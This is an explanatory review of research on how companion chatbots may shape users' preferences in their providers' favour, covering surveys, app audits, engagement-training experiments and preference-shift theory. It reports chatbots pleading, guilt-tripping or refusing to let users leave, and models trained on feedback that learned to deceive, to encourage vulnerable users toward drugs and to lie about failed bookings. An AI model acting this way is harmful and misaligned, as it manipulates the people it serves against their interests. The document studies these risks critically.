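# How companion AI can shape users' preferences in its provider's favour, and what that means for autonomy

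## What does it mean for a companion AI to shape preferences in its provider's favour?

Companion AIs are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. For example, a user types that it is late and says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays for another half hour. The chatbot's line is invented, but *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes, gives a similar one: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." The company may earn something from the extra half hour. The user has lost some sleep, though she may have enjoyed the chat. It is much less clear whether the exchange changed anything she wants, or only what she did that night.

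A user might give in to a companion AI's plea to keep talking out of politeness, then wish she had gone to bed. The plea has changed her behaviour but not her preferences. If the same thing happens most nights for three months, and by the end she no longer wants an early night, her preferences have changed too. That change is in the company's favour if the company earns more because of it.

### Companions, providers and preferences

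Companion AI includes apps that sell companionship outright, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants that many people confide in, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. For questions about influence, a general assistant counts as a companion when someone uses it as one. Some researchers define the category more narrowly. De Freitas and colleagues exclude ChatGPT because dedicated apps market an ongoing emotional relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five such apps, also excludes it but acknowledges that some use of ChatGPT is companionship.

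The provider is the company that trains or runs the system and earns money from its use. (Sometimes one company trains the model and another builds an app on it, and then their interests need not match.)

A preference is a disposition to want or choose one thing over another, and people have several kinds at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts them into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, longer commitments tied to a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. The user who says goodnight may want to keep chatting, aim to be awake for work, and think of herself as someone who keeps regular hours. A chatbot that strengthens the want has changed one of her preferences, even if her goal and self-image stay the same.

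Kanwal and Tran also argue that preferences keep changing, and that people form them partly by acting. They cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. The research is about choice in general, not chatbots, but a habit of staying up late could plausibly start the same way.

If every interaction helps to form preferences, then going to a gym, reading a novel, talking to a sister and using any chatbot all shape them. The word "shaping" therefore needs a narrower meaning to be useful.

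### Serving, informing and shaping

Suppose a user asks to practise Spanish for twenty minutes before bed, and the chatbot runs the exercise and stops. It has served a preference she already had. Another user plans to catch a midnight train, and the chatbot informs him that the last one leaves at 11:10. He changes his plan, but he still wants to get home.

Preference shaping is a change in what a person wants that new facts do not explain. Suppose a man used to phone his sister on Sunday evenings. After some months of Sunday chats with a companion AI, he would rather talk to it than to her, though he has learned nothing new about either.

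A rough test is to take the fact away and see whether the person's choice changes back. If the traveller learns that trains run until one o'clock after all, he returns to his old plan. In the brother's case, there is no fact to take away. The test does not sort every case cleanly. In the goodnight exchange, "I will be lonely" reads as a statement of fact about the chatbot. If a user stays because she believes it, she may be acting on a preference she has always had, not to hurt anyone, and on a belief she has no good grounds for. At least the first time, that looks more like misinformation than shaping. It becomes shaping if she later wants to stay whatever she believes about the chatbot's feelings.

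Shaping people's preferences is not wrong in itself. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to cultivate fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want cigarettes less. Whether shaping wrongs someone depends on what makes a desire their own, which is the subject of theories of autonomy.

A change in preferences is "in the provider's favour" if the provider gains from it, whether or not the user loses. An isolated man who comes to look forward to a daily chat, and feels better for it, has changed in a way that benefits the provider and may well be good for him. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the worrying version "preference laundering". Over a long interaction, a system's own objectives become part of what the user wants, so the system appears to serve the user's wishes while it steers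 them. The term describes a possibility and is not evidence of how often it happens.

### Four changes to look for

De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. At least three changes in a user could increase that income.

The preference that most directly serves the provider is wanting more time with the companion. A user who wants longer or more frequent chats sees more advertisements and has more reason to keep paying. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American adults who use chatbots for personal or social purposes, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and another 40% said they would miss it a bit. In the same survey, 27% said their bot at times wants to keep them talking.

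A user may also come to prefer the companion to other people. Friends and family compete with the app for the user's time, so a provider can gain when spending time with them becomes less appealing. In the same survey, 11% said they would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family, while 59% preferred friends and family and 27% valued both about equally. Only 6% said that their bot at times discourages them from talking with other people. So if companions do draw people away from each other, they probably don't usually do it by openly discouraging contact.

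Another preference that favours the provider is wanting what it or its sponsors sell, such as a premium tier of the app or a pair of shoes that comes up in conversation. Chatbots have opportunities to encourage this preference, since 41% of the people in the survey had used AI to explore major financial questions such as investments and big purchases. But this figure doesn't show whether any chatbot moved anyone towards a product.

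The fourth change is in how people speak. A regular user may pick up words or phrases that a chatbot uses often, though it is hard to see how a provider would make money from that. Speech habits are also not preferences in the ordinary sense, because few people decide to want a word. They are still relevant because researchers can measure them by counting words. If people's speech drifts towards a chatbot's when nobody stood to profit, then talking with a chatbot can change a person without anyone intending it. That would not mean the person's wants had changed too.

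The survey answers above describe people's preferences at one moment. Someone who prefers AI to her friends in May 2026 may have found her friends tiring for years before she tried a chatbot. Only a comparison over time, preferably an experiment, can show whether a companion produced a preference or people started using the companion because they already had that preference.

### Intended, designed and unplanned influence

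A company might deliberately make users dependent on its chatbot, for example by instructing it to answer every goodbye with a guilt-inducing plea so that people stay. But outsiders mostly see the chatbot's replies, not the instructions or the reasons behind them, so a claim about intent usually needs internal documents or an inference from incentives.

A companion AI can also influence its users without anyone intending to change them, through design choices made for other reasons. A provider gives its chatbot a memory, a name and a warm manner because customers like them, and some of those customers grow attached. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes how such a system and its user can alter each other. The user gives explicit signals, such as ratings and settings, and unintended ones, such as the topics she pursues or avoids, the replies she accepts or regenerates, and when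 she leaves. A system that records these signals adapts to them, she adapts to the changed system, and the cycle repeats, perhaps without her noticing.

Training on human ratings is the most important design choice of this sort. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large body of writing. They then ask people to rate or compare its replies, and adjust the model to make the kinds of reply people preferred more likely, often using a second model trained to predict the ratings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the approval typically comes from brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people use the finished product for a long time. Training can therefore favour flattering replies even if no one has examined how months of flattery would affect users.

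A system can influence users in ways its developers did not expect. GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered its users to an unusual degree, and OpenAI, its developer, described it as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may have led to deeper bonds than the developers intended. If speech habits spread from chatbots to people, that would be another example.

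These labels can change over time. Once a provider learns that a feature makes people attached, and keeps it because attachment is good for business, it can no longer call the effect unplanned. The effect on the user is the same whether or not the provider planned it, but the provider's intent changes how much blame it deserves and probably which remedy would work. A rule against manipulative scripts, for example, does little about an effect that comes out of training without any script.

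### How many people use AI this way

Recent surveys give answers from 4% to 33%, and the wording of the question explains a good deal of the spread.

At the low end, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), shows use for companionship at 4%.

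Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet were "AI companion users", a far higher figure. Its very broad definition included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of several purposes, including personal advice and, most commonly, amusement. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely (about 5% of adult internet users), and 32% had used it to discuss their feelings or things on their mind (about 9%). The two surveys therefore nearly agree on comparable questions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* gives the sample size as 4,031 internet users, with a target of 1,000 companion users among them.

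British figures are higher. A third of the 2,028 adults Kirk and colleagues surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 whether they had ever used an AI companion, giving Replika and Character.AI as examples. About 20% had. Nearly a third of those had tried one only once or twice, while 44%, or about 9% of the whole sample, used one at least weekly. These numbers are probably too high for the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts matched their online panel to the population by age, gender and region, but 93% of it had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in another British survey they cite.

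Using AI as a companion is common among young people in many countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI this way. Those who had were lonelier on average than those who had not. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to use AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

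Most of this companionship seems to take place on general assistants. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% of companionship users used general-purpose AI and 5% used AI designed for companionship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) draws on 467 American and British adults who talk with AI socially. About 75% of them named a general-purpose model as their companion, 20% a dedicated app, and 5% a chatbot inside a social platform. The sample does not represent either country, but participants were asked which system they regard as their companion, not just which chatbots they have opened.

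Dedicated companion apps still matter. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that some apps have tens of millions of users. Companionship is also a small part of what general assistants do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude are emotional, a category that includes advice and support as well as companionship.

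Many people who end up with an AI companion weren't looking for one. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes users of general tools who turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, some without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues also cite research on people who formed relationships with a chatbot in the course of ordinary work. These cases help distinguish serving a preference from shaping one. Replika can claim to serve an existing wish, since someone who downloads it presumably wanted a companion already. But a person who opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and now confides in it every night may not have wanted a companion before.

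Whether a study examines dedicated apps or general assistants also affects what it can establish. De Freitas and colleagues audited commercial companion apps, so their findings are evidence about those products but little evidence about ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues ran their experiments on a general model, Llama-3.1-70B, which they had adjusted to seek relationships more or less strongly. Their results apply to companion apps only to the extent that the apps behave like that model. Preference laundering has weaker support than either study's findings, because it is inferred from how companies train their systems and make money.

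## Why might a companion be built or trained to change what users want?

Which change in its users' wants pays a provider best depends on how it charges them.

### What each way of charging rewards

A flat subscription brings in the same money whether the user talks for ten minutes a day or three hours, so extra use mostly adds to the provider's computing bill. The provider still needs subscribers to renew, and it gains if they become unwilling to lose the companion. Financially, the ideal subscriber is very attached but talks little. With free users, the provider also gains from a desire to talk more, because an app that cuts them off after fifty messages can sell subscriptions to those who want to continue.

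A company that sells in-app purchases makes money when a user strongly wants something at a particular moment, such as a new voice or a few more messages that night. It makes little from a user's steady fondness for the companion. If spending has no limit, a few frequent buyers can bring in more than many users who never buy, so the company gains most by intensifying the wants of people who already spend freely.

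Advertising rewards openness to suggestion as well as time spent, since advertisers will pay more to reach people who act on what they see.

This argument is inferred from prices and doesn't show that any provider acts on these incentives. Providers also have a reason not to try to change what users want, since a user who feels manipulated may cancel and tell her friends. But users have difficulty noticing this kind of influence. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that a new paywall or an unannounced model update can change how the relationship feels without the user knowing that a company's decision caused the change.

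An early experiment suggests that keeping people talking and bringing them back are different goals. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, picked its replies. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, a second model scored them, and the user saw the winner. Chai tried different scoring models on separate groups of new users for thirty days. One model favoured replies that would probably keep the user talking. Conversations grew 24% longer than without scoring, and 12% more users came back on day 30. Another favoured replies that the user would probably accept without asking for a different one. Conversations grew only 4% longer, but 25% more users came back. An app that lives on advertising might choose the model that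 lengthens chats, and an app that lives on subscriptions the one that brings people back. (People may have returned simply because the chatbot was better company, so the experiment doesn't show that it changed their preferences.)

Long chats have some value even to a company that charges a flat fee, because they supply training data. Irvine and colleagues found that training the scoring model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

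### Training on what pleases at once

When developers train a chatbot on ratings of single replies or conversations, they select for whatever appeals immediately, such as warmth, agreement or a good joke. This can still create lasting demand for the chatbot, even though no rater judged replies by that effect. For example, someone who gets an hour of patient agreement from it every evening may start to find talking to his sister tiring by comparison.

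Meta has tested this kind of training on users of its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, and rewarded the chatbot for replies with high predicted scores. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. In a randomised trial, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the version without this training. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

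The training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. So training on approval doesn't always make a chatbot clingy. But Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

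Training on approval can also reward manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

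Two of their other results come closer to preference shaping. In one, simulated users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying a cigarette, and the trained chatbot left out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, because they had the users enjoy the act afterwards. In the other, a booking assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings. When the researchers removed training conversations that a second model flagged as harmful, the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip.

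The users in these experiments were programs, so the results show what such training can select for, but not how people would respond. They also show that manipulation doesn't require long-range planning. The conversations in the main experiments lasted one or two exchanges, and extending training to ten steps did not significantly increase harm, perhaps because the training became unstable.

### Training on long-run engagement

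A developer could instead train a chatbot to maximise use over weeks or months, usually with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward over some period, called the horizon. If the horizon is short, the user's preferences are effectively fixed, and the chatbot can earn reward only by suiting them. If the horizon is long, the chatbot can also earn reward by changing them, because the user's preferences on day 20 depend partly on what the chatbot did on days 1 to 19.

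In an invented example, a companion could follow either of two policies (rules for choosing replies). Under policy A, it gives the user a satisfying chat, and she uses it for 20 minutes every day. Under policy B, it satisfies her a little less at first because it spends part of each chat building attachment. It leaves stories unfinished and asks her to tell it her news before she tells anyone else. She uses it for 15 minutes on the first day and one minute more each day after that.

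| Days counted | Policy A, total minutes | Policy B, total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 140 | 126 |
| 10 | 200 | 195 |
| 11 | 220 | 220 |
| 30 | 600 | 885 |

Training favours A if it counts ten days of use and B if it counts thirty. Counting minutes of use over a long enough period will train the companion to make her attached, even if nobody writes that into the training target.

A longer horizon can also discourage tricks that users come to resent, though it still rewards influence that lasts. If the user tired of the unfinished stories and quit after day 12, B would total only 246 minutes, and A would be far ahead over thirty days. De Freitas and colleagues similarly think that guilt may hold a user for a while but not for long.

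Researchers worked on this problem before today's companion apps existed, mostly with recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a news or video feed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, noted that a program scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the program doesn't act on it, which is usually the case for programs that optimise only for the short term.

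To see when hiding fails, Krueger and colleagues used a small game in which a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point on the next step. They trained it only on the current step's score, so it should have refused the trade, and with ordinary training it did. Then they added an outer loop. Many copies trained side by side, and at intervals the best-scoring copies replaced the worst. Now the programs often took the trade, although the training inside each copy was as short-sighted as before. In a toy news recommender, the same outer loop made simulated readers' interests drift faster and further. (The researchers had built the readers to grow more interested in whatever they saw, so some drift was certain. The finding is that the outer loop increased it.)

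Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the conflict between engagement and users' original preferences, again in simulation. A recommender trained over a long horizon scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When scored by users' starting preferences, the long-horizon system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The researchers then trained a long-horizon system with a penalty for moving users away from their starting preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score was 5.28, about 30% below the version without the penalty, but its score by starting preferences rose to 6.21. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and they note that this won't be true everywhere.

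### Whose verdict counts, the first self's or the last?

Suppose that on day one the invented user thinks up to 20 minutes a day is time well spent, and that every minute beyond it is lost sleep. If each minute within her limit adds a point and each minute beyond it subtracts one, then over thirty days Policy A scores 600 and Policy B scores 285, because 300 of B's 885 minutes are beyond her limit. But by day 30 she has come to think that every minute was worth it, and by that standard B scores 885 and A still scores 600.

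*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models systems that can change what their users want. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action by one fixed rule. In this model, how the user scores an action depends on her state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. If $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action, judging each step by her preferences at that moment gives, in simplified form, a total of $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$. Judging every step by her starting preferences gives $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t)$. Engagement totals resemble the first sum, since each click or minute reflects what the user wants at the time.

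Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first push and gives it a reward of −100, but once converted he gives each further push +100, so the total reward is positive by the third step. They also prove that, in a simple setting where a person can move from one set of preferences to another but never back, changing the person is always the best policy over a long enough horizon if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it.

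Judging a system by users' starting preferences can trap people in those preferences. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and it keeps encouraging them even though he would have come to question them. A lonely man who at first wants only a chatbot for company could get stuck in the same way. Using final preferences is worse in one respect, because a system judged only by what users want at the end has a strong incentive to shape those wants in its favour.

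Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either rewards some unwelcome influence or forbids almost everything. One of their proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as well as having no system, and no alternative would suit all of those versions better. In the invented case, both policies pass, because the user on day one would prefer even B's 285 points to having no system, and neither policy is better than the other by both her first and her last preferences. The test can therefore rule out some disasters, but it gives no basis for choosing between A and B.

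Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) apply this problem to companionship in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to a person's goals while allowing for the way the two change each other over time. One way this can fail is what they call "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer chats, more disclosure or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no attacker to guard against.

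The proposal leaves designers with three dilemmas: whether a companion should serve the user's present self or future one, how a person's choices can stay her own when the system helps to form them, and how to weigh AI company against human company. For guidance, Kirk and colleagues use a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships. These needs are sensible to protect, and they provide a standard that doesn't shift whenever the user's wishes do. But the proposal is a framework, not a training method, and someone would still have to decide whether 44 minutes on day 30 meets those needs.

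### What providers have disclosed

Companies publish little about how they train companions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, calls the development of conversational AI "largely opaque" and then describes Meta's own methods in unusual detail. The stated goal is to increase engagement with Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, and Meta trains a model to predict those rankings. It trains other models on real use to predict, for example, whether a user will write again within ten minutes. Meta uses the predictions to select replies for training, and then applies reinforcement learning guided by the annotators' rankings.

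Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased use. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. One version did very well on the company's own predictions, but active users used it 2.9% less, so a provider can't increase engagement at will.

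Every training step in this process optimises a single reply, but Meta switched to a different form of reinforcement learning because it produced more engagement in the week-long tests. That resembles the arrangement Krueger and colleagues warned about, in which short-sighted training sits inside a process that selects for longer-run use. The resemblance is loose, since Meta compared a handful of versions over many months. A week is also short, and in the invented case a seven-day test would pick Policy A.

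Chai and the Meta AI team likewise trained on single replies and used longer-run behaviour to choose between scoring models or feedback signals. None of these three accounts describes training a chatbot directly on weeks of a user's behaviour. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals to explore in future, but warn that such long-term signals are hard to model. For now, the claim that companions learn to change their users because doing so is rewarded over months is an inference from theory, simulation and business incentives.

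Much less is public about the training of Replika and Character.AI. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive, who described something that is always there and never criticises, and asked, "how can you not fall in love with that?" The remark suggests that the company sees constant approval as part of the appeal, but doesn't show how it trains for it.

Outsiders can also infer a chatbot's possible incentives from its replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real companion conversations to estimate which rewards would best explain how each chatbot responds to vulnerable users. Character.AI's replies showed no dominant strategy, probably because the analysis pooled many user-created characters. Even a clear pattern would not establish its cause. A chatbot that behaves as if rewarded for agreeing may do so because of its training, its instructions or the character a user wrote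 for it.

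## How do companion apps hold on to users and sell to them?

A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is easier to interpret than most of what it writes, because the user has just made clear what she wants. A goodbye also tempts any company that earns money from engagement to keep her there, because it is a "voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", as De Freitas puts it in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). In logs from three chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in only 12% to 23% of conversations, but in more than half of very long ones.

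Researchers have used audits, experiments and interviews to study how apps keep users and charge them. An audit can show that a feature exists, but not whether it works. An experiment can show how the feature affects behaviour, though usually in an artificial setting. Interviews can show how people experience the feature.

### What the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four rounds of messages with a chatbot and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics.

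| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect (the chatbot will suffer) | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
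| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. In total, 374 of the five apps' 1,000 replies used a tactic, which gives the study's headline figure of 37%. That figure excludes Flourish, which used none of the tactics.

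Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would behave differently, and they take the result as a sign that an app's purpose affects its replies. But a single app is weak evidence, and the way the other five apps earn money doesn't predict their behaviour well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates of the five and Chai had the lowest.

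The 37% also depends on a broad definition of manipulation. After four friendly exchanges, a host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest, and many people would ask a friend where she was going. The blatant tactics were rarer. Pleas about the chatbot's suffering made up about 8% of the five apps' replies, and restraint, where the chatbot refuses to let the user go, made up about 5%. Even at that rate, restraint is odd behaviour for a product.

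### How people respond

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. (The paper's abstract counts four, apparently including the audit.)

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers did not test having Jessie ignore the goodbye.

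The last experiment tested whether the tactics would provoke a backlash. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange in a fictional app, where the companion answered a goodbye with one of the same five tactics or a neutral reply. They then rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app, among other measures.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
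|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The most effective was a teaser: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It raised the average number of messages by more than 14 times the average after a neutral farewell, which seems to be the source of the study's much-quoted "14×". The multiple is so large because people hardly wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The teaser added about three messages and 82 seconds.

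Part of that gain comes from the message used for comparison. "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation, while a user has to reply to find out what the "one more thing" is. A friend who said the same at the end of a visit would probably get a reply too.

After the chat, people rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity accounted for part of the teaser's effect. Anger helped to explain why people who got any of the five tactics wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, which would fit people sending short, irritated retorts. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the increases. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between replies, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people reported only afterwards.

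The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back to a manipulative reply. About 43% of these people were polite, and 15% were hostile or uncomfortable. When the chatbot Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, they asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another person who got the same reply offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

The absence of guilt may not carry over to real companions. Participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to take longer to develop. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might well feel guilty about leaving it. Curiosity takes hardly any time to develop. In the second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to resemble the US population, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

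The cruder tactics, restraint and emotional neglect, drew most of the backlash, making people much more inclined to quit, warn others and hold the company liable. The teaser had none of these effects, so a provider judging only by these results would choose it. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. Yet in his own data, people did rate the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral line, though they didn't want to quit over it. Noticing the manipulation may still offer some protection, since De Freitas and colleagues reported in April 2026 that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

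People gave these ratings after reading a single exchange and imagining the app. An attached user might forgive a clingy reply, or even like it, and a user who gets one every night might tire of it sooner than we would expect from the ratings.

### A delayed exit or a changed preference?

The experiments mostly suggest that people who stayed longer with Jessie still wanted what they had wanted before. In the conversations the researchers read, 75% of the people who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave. In the second experiment, the teaser did not change expected enjoyment, which stayed at about 57 on a 100-point scale, but it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68.

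The teaser created a want only in the narrow sense that it made people curious to hear one thing, and hearing it would normally satisfy that curiosity. A lasting change would mean that people wanted more of Jessie the next day without a teaser, but none of the experiments followed people that long. The experiments also can't show how well the tactics work on people who firmly want to leave, because participants were following instructions when they said goodbye.

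Nightly delays could still change what a user wants, though she might come to want less of the app if she resents them.

### How the apps sell

Companion apps do most of their selling outside the conversation, through menus, shops and payment screens. For the audit *Playing Games with My Heart*, a researcher recorded the screen while following a script through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. The script covered signing up, using the free features, buying a subscription and cancelling it. Two researchers independently coded each recording of the free and paid stages against a list of questions, such as whether the app hid a price or made one button much larger than another, and then compared their answers.

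They were looking mainly for dark patterns, designs that get users to act in the product's interest and against their own, whether or not anyone intended this. They recorded 276 instances, of which 87 concerned information, such as a missing price or a misleading claim, and 100 concerned the choices users were offered. The other 89 fitted neither category, and the coders disagreed about 12% of those. Some couldn't decide, for example, whether a pop-up advertisement was a dark pattern or just marketing.

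All five apps told users that a feature cost money only after they had tried to use it. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories of her chats, then showed her an offer to upgrade when she tried to look at them. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time she opened a chat. All five also sold things for their own virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent and tends to leave them with a little unspent credit as a reason to return. Linky let users gamble its currency on random draws of collectable cards.

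Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the user's relationship with the companion a level, as in a video game. Paradot users earned "relationship points", and higher levels in these apps unlocked features such as more "intimacy" with the character. All three apps also rewarded users with currency for opening the app each day. A user may log in just to collect coins, so daily use alone is poor evidence of attachment.

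Erotic content varied far more between apps. The researchers recorded 32 instances of erotic or objectifying content, 24 of them in Linky and none in Replika. Linky and HiWaifu showed sexualised images on their opening screens, before users had asked for any. Linky also sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings to stop them. The test account was for a "male" user who wanted to chat with women, so other users may see something different.

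The researchers counted 171 instances of humanlike design across the apps, from 18 in Linky to 58 in Paradot. Most often, the app implied that the character had feelings, desires or other inner states. Replika's character keeps a diary of what it supposedly did while the user was away. The character also appears behind the subscription screen and reacts warmly when the user buys it something. A purchase can therefore feel like a present, which makes the user's bond with the character part of the sales pitch.

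The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character said, "Wait, please don't go!" and that it would miss them deeply. Replika's and Linky's asked why. HiWaifu's reproached them a little but walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. One reply from each app can't show how often its characters respond this way.

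The counts also need careful interpretation because they record what coders noticed in one new user's tour of each app, so an app with more screens has more chances to score badly. The researchers didn't measure whether any feature made people spend money or keep using the app. Some users clearly want humanlike characters. In a search of Google Play reviews, the researchers found more praise than complaints about this feature, though one reviewer called Nomi's companion "cool and creepy".

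### How users experience it

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in response to diary prompts, such as one asking for a bedtime conversation. Of the 16, ten had used dedicated companion apps, and six had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

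One participant, a 23-year-old woman, used an app called BIMOBIMO that gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her. Winning him back took so many messages that she often ran out, and the app demanded payment. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she told the researchers.

Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. An ordinary dark pattern might rush users with a countdown clock beside a special offer. In the BIMOBIMO case, the user pays because she wants to make up after a quarrel.

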